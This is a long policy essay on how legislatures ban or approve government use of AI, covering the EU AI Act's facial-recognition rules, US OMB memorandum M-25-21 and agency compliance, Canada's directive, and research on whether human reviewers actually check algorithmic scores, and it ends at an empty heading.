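The European Commission gives the example of police who set up cameras at the entrances to a city festival, with a watchlist of people wanted for drug trafficking and sexual offences. Drug trafficking is on the list of crimes that permit this use, but most sexual offences other than rape and the exploitation of children are not. The larger problem is that the police are scanning the crowd in the hope of finding anyone on the watchlist. They could use the system if they had a photograph of one man wanted under a European Arrest Warrant for drug trafficking and reason to believe that he would attend. The cameras would still examine every face at the gate. Article 5 limits whom the police may look for, where and for how long, but within those limits the system may scan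 any number of other people.

In an urgent case the police may start without permission if they request it within 24 hours, and they may register the system later. The Act does not let them delay the impact assessment, so a force that expects emergencies needs to have one ready. If the judge refuses permission, the police must stop at once and delete the data and the results. This safeguard works well for a week-long search, but a festival may be over before the request reaches a judge, and deleting a match does not undo the arrest that followed it.

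Whether Article 5 amounts to a ban here depends on the country. Where parliament has passed no law, the police face a complete ban, even when a child has been kidnapped. Where it has passed one, they can seek approval for the purposes the law names, but no judge can approve any other use. The default is therefore prohibition, and an exception needs both a law, which parliament may decline to pass for any reason, and approval from a judge, who applies set conditions. The annual reports must include the number of decisions on requests and their results, which will help to show how much the need for a judge's approval limits use. Ireland may choose not to apply the ban and its procedure, and Denmark has a similar freedom, because both have opt-outs from EU law in this field.

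### The national security exemption and the Commission's guidelines

The AI Act does not apply to systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. This exclusion depends on the purpose, regardless of who does the work. An intelligence agency, or a private company it hires, may run live facial recognition to gather intelligence without any of the steps above. If the police then borrow the system to look for a drug dealer, the Act applies to that use. It also applies to a supplier who markets one product for both national security and police work.

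Terrorism falls on both sides of this line. The EU's Court of Justice includes preventing terrorist attacks in its definition of national security, while Article 5 lists it among the purposes for which police need permission. A government could therefore be tempted to give a search to its intelligence service to avoid asking a judge. The court has held that a state cannot escape EU law merely by invoking national security, but people cannot challenge a secret operation they don't know about. An exemption based on purpose is still narrower than one that names agencies, which would exempt everything those agencies do.

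The Commission approved its guidelines in draft on 4 February 2025, two days after the bans took effect. BioDiritto's *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) dates their enactment to July 2025, and the Bundesnetzagentur notes that they have been available in all the EU's official languages since 29 July. They are not binding, because only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of the Act. Police lawyers will still rely on them, since they are the source of the test of whether a suspect has left the scene, the festival example and the exclusion of headscarves. The Commission stresses that each case needs its own assessment. In Kaplow's terms, Article 5 looks like a rule but relies a good deal on standards, because the legislature left police forces and courts to define "significant delay" later. A drafter who cares where such a line is drawn should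 define it in the statute.

### Keeping AI out of a whole role or sector

Italy wrote a much shorter rule for its courts. Article 15 of the Italian Parliament's *Legge 23 settembre 2025, n. 132* (2025), which took effect on 10 October 2025, reserves judicial decisions to the magistrate, a word that in Italian includes public prosecutors. The rule does not contain the word "solely" or list any exceptions.

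The word "decision" in the article is hard to interpret. If software reads the file and drafts the judgment, and the judge only signs it, the judge has arguably still made every decision the article mentions. EU law does not settle the question, since the AI Act classes software that helps judges research and interpret facts and law as high-risk, and therefore lawful. The Consiglio Superiore della Magistratura (CSM), the council that governs the Italian judiciary, has had to work out the limits. The CSM's *Raccomandazioni sull'uso dell'intelligenza artificiale nell'amministrazione della giustizia* (2025), adopted two days before the law took effect, are based on legality, transparency, proportionality and the judge's freedom to decide. In July 2026 the council allowed AI to process case documents on an experimental basis, within an authorised technical environment, and distinguished between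 reconstructing a case and evaluating it. The practical limit on AI in Italian courts therefore changed within a year, under the same principle that judges decide. A role-based ban probably has to work this way, but it gives the body that interprets "decision" much of the legislature's power.

School authorities have based bans on age and on who uses the software. *New York bans AI in primary school, three months after Norway did* (Stan, 2026) reports that New York City is removing all student-facing generative AI, which produces text or images, from its classes for two-year-olds through eighth grade, affecting about 600,000 pupils. The city also bans companion chatbots outright. The moratorium covers the 2026–27 school year and needs a new decision to continue. In high schools, up to 50,000 pupils may join five pilot programmes, with at most five classes per school. Norway banned generative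 AI in its primary schools nationwide in June 2026.

The New York rule is easy to apply because it covers "student-facing" AI, which the district can take off pupils' devices, but it doesn't cover a teacher who marks essays with a chatbot. By contrast, Stan points out that the AI Act regulates AI used *on* pupils, such as grading software, but not the AI that does their homework. A legislature worried about both uses would need two clauses. By the time New York's moratorium ends, the city's pilots will have produced evidence about teenagers, which is of limited use in deciding whether a seven-year-old should have a chatbot.

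Maggy Krell, a Democratic member of the California State Assembly, planned to introduce a constitutional amendment on 7 December 2026 that would bar AI from replacing human decision-making in lawmaking. Two-thirds of each house would have to approve it, and then the voters. NPR's *A California lawmaker wants to stop AI from being used to write* (2026) reports that legislators could still use AI to research, compare and summarise laws. The amendment would invalidate a law in which AI had replaced human decisions, but Krell did not explain how anyone would establish that it had.

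The scope of the rule depends entirely on the verb "replace." Alexander Kolodin, a Republican state representative in Arizona, used ChatGPT in 2024 to help draft part of a bill on political deepfakes, and it is hard to say whether it replaced any of his decisions. Legislators have long relied on staff to write their bills, and sometimes introduce lobbyists' drafts almost unchanged. Krell's amendment would allow a lobbyist's text that nobody in the legislature had thought about, but might invalidate the same text if a chatbot wrote it. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told NPR that such a rule needs to be precise about what it forbids and to whom.

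The penalty makes the vagueness worse. Anyone who lost a lawsuit under a new statute could argue that a chatbot had chosen the crucial number in it, and if a court agreed, everyone who had relied on the statute would lose its protection. Requiring legislators to disclose their use of AI, and penalizing those who hide it, would be easier to enforce and would harm fewer bystanders, but it would not exclude AI from anything.

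### One clause, written three ways

Suppose a legislature wants to stop software from taking housing benefit away from families. A first draft might read:

> No agency may end a person's housing benefit based solely on the output of a generative AI system.

This is too narrow. The word "solely" gives the agency an argument whenever a clerk clicks "confirm" after each result. "Generative" leaves out predictive models and fixed points tables, which can do the same damage. "End" leaves the agency free to suspend a payment for a year or cut it to one euro. A drafter who has heard these objections may overcorrect:

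> No agency may use an automated system in connection with housing benefit.

Nothing escapes this version, including the program that adds up rent and income, the transcript of a claimant's phone call and the automatic reminder to renew a claim. It also forbids software that finds families who are missing out on money they are owed. An office can't run on those terms, so its staff would ignore the ban or its lawyers would find a reading that emptied it. A better draft names the protected decisions, the person who must make them and what that person may not see beforehand:

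> (1) Only an official may refuse, reduce, suspend or end a person's housing benefit. (2) Before deciding, the official may not see any computer-generated score, ranking, recommendation or summary about that person. (3) The agency may use computer systems to transcribe and search documents, and to calculate an amount from facts an official has established. (4) A decision that breaches this section has no effect. An official must decide again, and existing payments continue until then.

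The term "computer system" avoids an argument over whether a points table is AI. The four verbs in paragraph 1 cover the ways of taking money away and leave the agency free to automate grants and increases. Paragraph 2 replaces "solely" so that a court can use the agency's records to check whether a recommendation appeared on the screen, and doesn't have to work out how hard the official thought about it. Under paragraph 4 the agency bears the loss from its own breach, whereas in California the loss would fall on whoever relied on the law.

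The clause denies officials summaries that might have been accurate and saved them hours, so it suits a legislature that has reasons other than accuracy for wanting people to make these decisions. It deliberately lets the agency use a risk score to choose which families its inspectors visit, as long as the score doesn't reach the official who decides. However, an official who finds an inspection report in the file can guess that the score was high. To close that gap, the legislature would have to add selection for inspection to the list in paragraph 1, or require separate approval for the score.

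## Running an approval regime

Suppose a legislature bans software from decisions on housing benefit but lets the agency seek approval for a risk score used to pick families for inspection. Someone then has to find out that the score exists, judge how much harm it could do, test it, monitor it in use and switch it off if it fails. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21), a memorandum the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued on 3 April 2025, sets out these steps for US federal agencies and gives them a year to comply.

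### From inventory to shutdown

Imagine that a federal agency wants to use the score, and that a supplier has trained the model on records of past inspections.

The work starts with an inventory of AI uses, which each agency sends to OMB and posts in a public version at least once a year. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies are exempt. OMB's definition of AI leaves out software that only follows rules written by people, so a fixed points table would not be listed, even if it led inspectors to the same families as the trained model. In *GenAI in the public sector*, Albert Sanchez-Graells, a law professor at the University of Bristol, criticised the same gap in a 2023 draft of US policy. He argues that simple automation shares risks such as discrimination with AI, and that managing it well would prepare agencies for AI.

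The agency next decides whether the use is high-impact, meaning that the AI's output is a "principal basis" for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety. OMB presumes this for 15 categories of use, including detecting fraud against government services and deciding whether someone remains eligible for a benefit. The housing score is therefore presumed high-impact. However, an official can conclude in writing that it doesn't meet the definition, perhaps because an inspector visits the family before anyone changes its payments. The official must notify the agency's chief AI officer, who can overrule the finding, but OMB sees the finding only on request. OMB states that a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight, so the inspector's involvement doesn't by itself make the score exempt.

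If the score is high-impact, the agency must complete an impact assessment before using it. The assessment covers the purpose, the expected benefit compared with the existing process, the quality of the data, the effects on privacy and civil rights, the costs and a schedule for reassessment. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment and records any concerns. The reviewer's comments must go to another official, who then signs to accept the risk and may do so despite those concerns. OMB wants this official to be at the "lowest appropriate level" and encourages agencies to choose someone accountable for the programme's results.

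The agency must also test before launch how the system is likely to perform in real use. If the supplier won't share the model, the agency can submit cases and look at the answers, or give the supplier test data and collect the results. A good test of the housing score would run it on last year's files plus a random sample of families, and check whether it picks the families whom inspectors found to be overpaid. The random sample is needed because the files cover only families whom somebody chose to inspect, so a model could do well on them by repeating old suspicions.

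OMB defines human oversight as training operators, giving them suitable ways to intervene and building in a fail-safe where practicable. It does not require a person to make every decision. Even this level of oversight needs staff, and an IT official at the Agriculture Department said that cuts have made it untenable to keep a human in the loop (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). The reviewers who remain may also miss errors.

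Under the memorandum, people affected by a decision should get a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate", and an agency may use its existing appeals process. A family that loses its housing benefit could appeal through that process, but the agency need not tell it about the score. A family that gets three needless inspections has no decision to appeal. The memorandum itself gives neither family any rights, because it governs only the agencies.

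After launch, the agency monitors the score for worse performance and unlawful discrimination, and watches for changes in the setting where it is used. A new rent allowance, for example, could immediately make a pattern from last year's overpayments useless.

A chief AI officer can waive any of these practices for a particular system after determining, in a written risk assessment, that compliance would increase the overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer can't delegate this power, must renew each waiver every year and must report it to OMB within 30 days. The agency must also publish a summary. A small, short pilot doesn't have to meet the full set of practices if the chief AI officer certifies it, but the agency must still apply them where practicable. People should be able to opt out of a pilot where possible, although an agency is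 unlikely to offer that choice to people it suspects of fraud.

An agency must safely stop using any high-impact AI that doesn't comply. To stop using the housing score safely, the agency needs another way to choose inspections the next morning, so it should keep its old method usable.

### What changed from the 2024 memorandum

M-25-21 replaced M-24-10, which the Biden administration had issued in March 2024. *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026), written for the Federation of American Scientists, compares the two. M-25-21 kept the impact assessment, testing, training, human oversight and waivers, but merged the "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" categories into the single high-impact one. It loosened the independent review, which the chief AI officer or an advisory board used to carry out and an uninvolved colleague can now do. It also replaced continuous monitoring with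 periodic reassessment and added the exemption for pilots.

People outside government lost the most. M-24-10 required agencies to publish a plain-language notice, notify people harmed by a decision and, for rights-impacting systems, offer a way to opt out. M-25-21 contains none of these duties. It also has no explicit duty to check whether a system performs worse for some demographic groups, as EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026) points out. The 2024 rules would have required the housing agency to look for such differences in its score. It must still describe the protected groups in its data and plan for unlawful discrimination, but it can do both without measuring error rates for each group.

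Langevin also considers the waiver test more permissive than before. The evidence for that is weaker, because the 2023 draft that Sanchez-Graells quoted already allowed a waiver for an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations".

### The same score in Canada and the EU

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the Treasury Board introduced in 2019, bases a federal department's duties on a score for each system. The department answers a questionnaire about the decision, the people it affects, the algorithm and the data. The answers place the system at one of four impact levels, from brief and reversible effects at level I to permanent ones at level IV. The directive covers fixed rules as well as trained models. It also covers assessments that feed into a decision, so it would still apply to the housing agency's system even though an inspector comes later.

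A score that leads to evictions might reach level III. A person would then have to make the final decision, and the deputy head, the department's top official, would have to approve the system. At level IV, the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, must approve it. The department must publish the completed assessment, so a tenants' group can read and dispute the answers.

A flaw in the scoring is that consultation and good documentation can remove the duty to have a human decide, even though they don't make an eviction any easier to reverse. A department that earns at least 80% of the points available for mitigation gets a 15% reduction in its impact score. A system with a raw score of 56% would therefore fall from level III, which starts just above 50%, to level II, where software may decide without a person.

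The EU AI Act starts from a list of uses. It classes AI as high-risk if public authorities use it to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. A system that scores probable overpayment very likely qualifies. The Act exempts AI that only prepares a human assessment, unless it profiles people. Under the US definition, a system that profiles people could still fall outside the rules if it only prepares a human assessment.

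The Act then divides the duties between the supplier and the agency. The supplier must manage risks, control the quality of the training data, write technical documentation, build in logging and human oversight, and meet standards of accuracy. For benefits systems, the supplier checks its own compliance and declares that the product conforms. The agency must assign trained staff with authority to intervene, keep the logs, monitor the system, and tell people that it is using high-risk AI on them. As a public body, it must also complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before first use and send the results to the market surveillance authority. It may not use a high-risk system that is missing from the EU database. The EU has postponed these duties, so they do not yet bind a benefits agency.

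| Question about the housing score | United States | Canada | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would a fixed points table count? | No | Yes | No |
| Who classifies the system? | An agency official | The department, by questionnaire | The supplier, using the Act's list |
| Must a person make the final decision? | Not in every case | At levels III and IV | The Act requires oversight, and the GDPR limits full automation |
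| Who lets it start? | The official who accepts the risk | The deputy head at level III, the Treasury Board at level IV | The supplier and the agency, which notifies an authority |
| Must people hear about it? | No | Through a public notice from level II | Yes, individually |

Only Canada makes an agency wait for another body's consent, and only at the highest level. In the other cases, the agency, sometimes with its supplier, decides that it has met the conditions and goes ahead.

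### The deadline of 3 April 2026

US agencies had until 3 April 2026 to apply the practices to their high-impact AI or stop using it. For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop reporters asked 28 agencies what they had done.

The Department of Veterans Affairs gave the most evidence of compliance, filling in nine compliance fields for each of its 90 deployed high-impact uses, which include help with reading colonoscopies and breast exams. It moved four others back to an earlier stage or retired them, which exempted them from the practices. The Department of Labor said it had paused or ended every use that fell short. NASA reported that its one high-impact use had the proper safeguards, but its inventory listed the independent review as unfinished.

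Other agencies reclassified systems as not high-impact. The Environmental Protection Agency did this with a records management system, and the Department of Energy did it with two versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. These changes may well be correct, since an office assistant is rarely the principal basis for a decision about anyone's rights. But an outsider can't tell whether an agency reclassified a system to correct a mistake or to avoid the requirements for high-impact systems.

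FedScoop found one waiver in use, for a tool that searches documents for lessons learned at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The Department of Energy had classified that tool as not high-impact, so it didn't need the waiver. The low number of waivers doesn't show that agencies are following the required practices, because an agency that wants to avoid them will rarely choose a waiver. A waiver takes a risk assessment by the chief AI officer, a report to OMB and a yearly renewal, whereas any appropriate official can reclassify a system as not high-impact with a written note.

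The departments of Justice, Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, and Homeland Security had posted no update and did not reply. Homeland Security had been working through a partial government shutdown for more than 50 days, but it also ran some of the systems with the most serious consequences.

One of them is Mobile Fortify, an app for immigration officers. An officer points a phone at someone, and the app sends the person's face, fingerprints or identity document to Customs and Border Protection (CBP), whose systems return possible matches from government records. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) began using it on 20 May 2025, seven weeks after OMB issued the memorandum. Eight months later, officers were using the app in the field while DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory* still listed the testing, impact assessment, independent review, fail-safe and appeal process for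 ICE's use as in progress.

ICE arguably had until April 2026 to finish its impact assessment. But an assessment written after a year of arrests can't prevent any of them, and by then the agency has trained its officers on the app and reorganised their work around it. A legislature could avoid this by limiting the grace period to systems already in use when the rule takes effect.

Homeland Security later updated its inventory. By 12 June, according to EconoTimes, the department stated in the Mobile Fortify entry that "sufficient monitoring protocols" existed. It gave no results from them and no error rate, so the public still can't learn from the entry how often the app names the wrong person. ICE also noted that it does not train, test or evaluate the matching models, because they belong to CBP.

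### How approval fails

#### Reclassification

The "principal basis" test gives agencies a reason to argue that a person makes the real decision. In January 2026 Homeland Security listed 51 high-impact uses and 46 others that OMB presumes are high-impact but officials had decided were not, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026). One of the 46 was ELITE, a tool from the software company Palantir that extracts addresses from warrants and other records to help officers find people to deport. The department reasoned that ELITE only produces addresses, which is true, but a wrong address can still send armed officers to the wrong home.

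Government-wide advice can have the same effect on hundreds of systems at once. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) told agencies that AI used to evaluate job applicants is generally not high-impact, although hiring is on OMB's list. OPM argues that an official who independently reviews the data and the reasoning supplies a separate justification for the decision (FedScoop, *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use*, 2026). This is sound if the official does that review. Few people would with 800 applications and a ranked list, and the practices that might reveal the problem no longer apply.

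A downgrade is a sign of evasion when the system hasn't changed and the agency publishes no reason, especially near a deadline. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that CBP downgraded an identity tool for travellers without explanation and erased the safeguard information it had already published. ICE moved a licence plate reader back to "pilot" about nine months after it had gone into operation, and also deleted the reader's safeguard fields. But the same update raised an airport screening tool to high-impact.

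A drafter can make evasion harder by requiring the agency to keep the old entry online, publish the reason for a downgrade and wait 60 days before dropping any safeguard. Removing the words "principal basis" would help more. The rule could instead cover any AI output about a person that an official sees before making a decision, because it is easier to check whether the official saw the output than how much it mattered.

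#### Missing inventories

Reviewers can't assess an AI system that is missing from an agency's inventory. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that the Small Business Administration declared no high-impact AI in April, but in September its inspector general found that the inventory omitted a pilot for detecting fraud in pandemic loans. Managers said the pilot wasn't high-impact, even though it could flag people's loans as fraudulent. The inspector general disagreed. EconoTimes notes that an earlier audit found Homeland Security had left 66 uses on its internal inventory off the public one without formal justification.

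The best sign that an agency's AI inventory is incomplete is a mismatch with other records. The Small Business Administration, for example, had signed a $300,000 contract with Palantir for fraud prevention in January, and the contract was public. An auditor can compare the inventory with contracts, software licences and job advertisements in an afternoon. A rule that forbids payment for any unlisted system would give the agency's finance staff a reason to make the comparison before an auditor does.

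An inventory can be complete and still give the public little useful information. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found in February that Homeland Security's inventory contained the required information. The auditors were checking whether the fields were filled in. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026), in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, argue that the department and ICE have failed to meet even the administration's minimal standards of transparency. Families and travellers need to know how often a system is wrong, so an inventory should include a field for its error rate.

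#### Self-approval

The official who accepts the risk of the housing score may also have promised the minister that it will save money. The independent reviewer works for the same agency and cannot block the launch. Reviewers in this position can still be useful, because a written objection is awkward to ignore and easy for an inspector general to find later. But an agency can wear down or replace a reviewer who objects too often.

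An approval process deserves suspicion if it never refuses anything or if a system's operational date is earlier than the date of its impact assessment, as with Mobile Fortify. Agencies should publish how many proposals they reject or send back, along with the operational and impact assessment dates for every system.

Weak capacity can look like deliberate leniency from outside, because an agency with one overworked reviewer will approve nearly everything even if nobody intends it to. Langevin found that the Court Services and Offender Supervision Agency, a small body that supervises people on probation and parole in Washington, was still developing its procedures for high-impact AI and waivers. Some chief AI officers have a dedicated staff, while others hold the post alongside unrelated jobs.

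#### One officer with two jobs

M-25-21 makes the chief AI officer responsible for both promoting AI and overseeing compliance, and lets that officer grant waivers. A White House fact sheet described these officers as "change agents and AI advocates", according to MeriTalk, a news service on government technology. Combining the jobs has some advantages, since an officer who wants AI to succeed has reason to fix a bad system before it causes a scandal, and knows the systems better than an outsider would. But when a launch date is near, the officer must choose between the two duties, and only a delay causes problems that everyone can see immediately.

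Homeland Security has widened this power. FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (2026) reported in October that a new directive lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of the directive's requirements, including its bans. One of those bans covers improper large-scale surveillance and predictions of people's future behaviour. A waiver must be consistent with law and government-wide policy, but it has no expiry date and needs no review by the privacy or civil rights offices. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objected that a ban officials can waive themselves doesn't count as a rule. The directive has in effect turned the department's bans into an approval regime in which one official grants the approvals.

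The General Services Administration offers a modest alternative, sending waiver requests to a board of senior officials as well as to the chief AI officer. Splitting the chief AI officer's post would be cleaner. One person would promote AI, and another, reporting to the inspector general, would grant waivers and order shutdowns.

### An independent approving authority

Sanchez-Graells saw the lack of independence as a central risk in the 2023 draft. He noted that the draft did not explain on what grounds OMB could challenge a waiver, and he wanted reviewers to have no part in either developing a system or using it later. He also argues more broadly that public bodies should need permission before adopting digital technologies. Under this approach, large language models would stay out of the public sector unless someone proved that their use would not harm individual rights or wider public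 interests, and that any remaining risks were under control.

An independent authority would address several of the failures. It could itself classify the housing score, refuse it without fear of the housing minister, and compare it with similar scores elsewhere. Its staff would see hundreds of systems, while a small agency sees one or two. Suppliers would learn that a product rejected for one department won't be approved unchanged for another.

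The obvious objection to case-by-case approval is the workload. Veterans Affairs and Homeland Security alone had about 187 uses that were high-impact or presumed so. If each review took one person 30 working days, the first round would occupy about 26 full-time reviewers for a year, not counting repeat reviews after updates. A national government could staff this, but only if the authority leaves routine tools alone and reviews similar systems together. If the authority falls behind, ministers will want a lack of response to count as approval, as it did under the French law of 1978. A better way to handle delays is to give a named system a short, published extension that expires automatically.

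An authority's independence also depends on who controls its appointments and budget. If the government can dismiss its head, the authority is only slightly more independent than a chief AI officer. It may also come to depend on the agencies for information, or measure its success by the number of approvals it issues. Sanchez-Graells's standard of proof is very demanding if it means that a system may never harm anyone's rights, because human officials don't meet that standard either. It is fairer to compare the system with the staff it would replace.

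### Default prohibitions in Ireland and the Netherlands

Two governments have tried restricting generative AI tools by default. Irish guidelines, updated in May 2025, recommend that public bodies block these tools and allow them only as an exception, for an approved business case. Under the guidelines, staff should not use a tool until the department has assessed its risks, written a usage policy and made employees aware of safe use. Dutch guidance from December 2024 took the provisional position that central government could not, in principle, use "non-contracted" tools such as ChatGPT where this risked breaking the law, unless the supplier and the user could demonstrate compliance. Sanchez-Graells praises both as responsible defaults.

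The Irish recommendation covers generative AI in general, while the Dutch one concerned tools that staff use without a government contract, which may send citizens' data to a company on the company's terms. The Dutch recommendation would not have applied to a ministry that had negotiated a contract, even if its tool gave equally poor answers. Neither would cover the housing score, because the model predicts overpayments and doesn't generate text.

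A default prohibition helps most with missing inventory records. Under M-25-21, an agency that forgets to list a tool can keep using it until someone notices. Under a default prohibition, the network blocks the tool until someone requests it, and the request creates the record. Staff can still get around the block by using their own phones, and suppliers can add AI to software the office already has. The agency therefore needs to offer staff an approved alternative that is good enough to use, and it needs a contract term that keeps new AI features switched off until it agrees to them.

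Neither default prevents self-approval. In Ireland, for example, the department can still approve its own business case. A legislature could combine the two remedies for the uses on a list like OMB's. The housing score would stay off until an authority outside the agency had classified and approved it. That approval would expire after two years or at the next major change to the model, and the agency would then have to provide the score's error rates to keep using it.

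## Checking that a human official really decides

The housing score's error rate shows how often the software is wrong, but the official who sees the score next affects how many of those mistakes reach a family. Both bans and approval regimes assume that this official really decides. Article 22 of the GDPR and the laws modelled on it stop applying once a person takes a real part in the decision. Approval regimes usually make human oversight a condition of starting. Italy's rule for its courts works only if the judge does more than sign, and US policy on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment". If the official approves whatever appears on the screen, the agency is running a fully automated system that the ban doesn't cover, or an approved system without its main safeguard.

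### Green's survey of oversight policies

Policymakers have rarely checked whether officials can do this job. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 documents, mostly laws or bills. The rest were official guidance or papers on disputed risk scores in American criminal justice and child protection. Twenty restricted "solely" automated decisions, 14 stressed the official's discretion to depart from the algorithm, and seven called for "meaningful" human input. All 41 rested on the assumption that a person can recognise and correct a bad recommendation.

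Green concluded that people can't do this reliably. Limits on "solely" automated decisions protect few people, because a person already makes the final decision in most high-stakes public systems, and an agency can avoid the rule for any other system by adding a clerk to the process. Officials with real discretion often use it badly. Police in London judged the matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they actually were. Judges in several US jurisdictions made the opposite error, frequently overriding recommendations to release defendants. They also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

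None of the policies that asked for "meaningful" input defined the word. They suggested that officials should understand how the system works, but in some experiments explanations made people trust a recommendation more even when it was wrong. Training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it.

Green's underlying explanation is that agencies buy an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to find its mistakes, which is harder than making the prediction themselves. This explanation is most convincing when the official sees only the data the software used. A caseworker who has met the family may know something that isn't in that data. Green cites an evaluation of a child-protection score in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the score's errors.

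A useless check can also do harm by shifting blame onto the people who use the system. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a wrong facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigators, and the system's suppliers blamed its users. But the chief himself admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and the department's leaders, not the detective, had chosen to use it.

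### Experiments on automation bias

Later experiments suggest that the size of the problem depends a good deal on who is checking and under what conditions. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with members of the public on identification tasks done with AI advice. The cadets showed less automation bias. When the advice was wrong, they followed it in 8.3% of cases (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%), compared with 18.2% (15.0% to 21.3%) for the public, after adjustment for other differences between the participants. The cadets' training may explain the gap, but so may the kind of person who gets into West Point, since people were not assigned to the academy at random.

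The effort needed to override an AI also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions marked as coming from an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort, or if they already thought well of AI. Green mentions agencies that require a written justification and a supervisor's approval to override an algorithm, but not to agree with it. An agency that wants reasons on file should ask for them in both cases.

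*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) includes nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers, who earn more by working fast, on questions such as whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that found no bias used experts on tasks from their own field, and other studies of this kind found much less bias. This is reassuring about a judge who has time to read the file. It is less reassuring about a benefits official, who has expert knowledge but, like the online workers, has a reason to hurry because of a daily quota.

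### When a score counts as the decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has made it a legal question whether an official actually relies on a score. It did so in a German credit-score case, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as SCHUFA. A lender had refused a woman a loan, and she asked the credit agency SCHUFA for the data behind her score. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the lending decisions.

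The court treated the score itself as the decision because the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the ruling depends on this factual finding. The judgment sets no threshold, so it leaves open whether a score that officials follow 80% of the time would count as a decision.

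A line in the staff manual stating that the official decides is a poor defence for an agency whose own figures show otherwise. A score that staff nearly always follow will generally need a law authorising it. That law must contain safeguards against error and discrimination, and it must let people obtain human intervention, give their views and challenge the decision. They can also ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. Because the court treats Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, an agency can breach it even if no claimant complains. If the agency buys its scores, the supplier may be making the decision and may need its own legal authority.

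Austria's public employment service, the AMS, used software to sort jobseekers into groups with high, medium and low prospects, which affected the support they could get. An adviser made the final decision. Ferrari Zumbini and Monaco (2025), in *Automated Decisions in Public Administration Processes*, recount that Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied the SCHUFA test two weeks after the CJEU's judgment, even though the AMS used the tool itself and no outside lender was involved. The AMS had instructed its advisers not to accept the results unquestioningly. The court held that this instruction alone did not rule out the software's result being decisive, and sent the case back to a lower court.

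Austria's public employment service (AMS) won in the lower court in September 2025. According to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*, the court relied on a combination of safeguards. Advisers interviewed each jobseeker before assessing them, and had to depart from the software's result if their own assessment differed. The software could not overwrite their corrections. The offices also tracked how often advisers changed results, so that managers could step in if an adviser accepted everything. The data protection authority objected that people tend to adopt recommendations anyway, but the court saw no indication that these advisers would. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) notes that the authority can still try an extraordinary appeal.

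The interview and the tracking are better safeguards than the training and instructions, which Green's evidence suggests people often fail to follow. But tracking provides evidence only once there are results, and this project will have none. The AMS had to delete the tool's data in 2020, so the project is over even though the AMS won its legal case, according to The International's *AMS Wins Legal Battle Over Scrapped Job-Matching Tool*.

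### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Reviewers can also fail without deferring to the software. From 2013, the Dutch tax authorities used a model to score applications for childcare benefit by their risk of being wrong. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the model compared each application with past ones and added points for several dozen risk factors, including whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The authorities approved low-risk applications automatically. An official reviewed each application the model selected as high-risk, so a person decided every case in which a family stood to lose money.

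The official was not told why the score was high. The law and the authorities' reading of it were also very harsh, and a missing signature could lead them to reclaim everything a family had received. The authorities were under pressure to recover enough money to pay for their fraud detection. Parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer. Tens of thousands of people were affected. Many ended up in debt, and some lost their homes. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

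A Dutch government study, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), later examined what the reviewers had done. The model had selected nearly 93,000 applications for manual handling, about 26,000 for childcare benefit and the rest for rent benefit. Officials reduced or stopped the benefit in 60% to 70% of cases. Staff then compared 1,200 of these files with 1,200 from other checks and found no sign that officials had treated the model's selections more harshly. In the childcare sample, 221 of the applicants the model selected had not fully answered a request for documents, and only 71 of them got a reminder. In the comparison group, 14 of 197 such applicants got one. Where officials sent no reminder, they went straight to cutting or stopping the benefit.

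Automation bias therefore explains little of this. Officials were applying harsh rules to anyone whose case reached them, and only about 5,500 of the more than 80,000 people selected by the model were later recognised as victims of the affair. By mid-2021 the state had compensated 19,000 parents, so most victims must have come to the authorities' attention in other ways. The model did discriminate in choosing whom to check, but a reviewer had almost no chance of noticing this. The sampled files contained no data on nationality, and a form with a missing signature looks the same whether the model picked it fairly or not. To find such bias, someone has to compare the people the model selected with those it passed over.

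### Measuring the review

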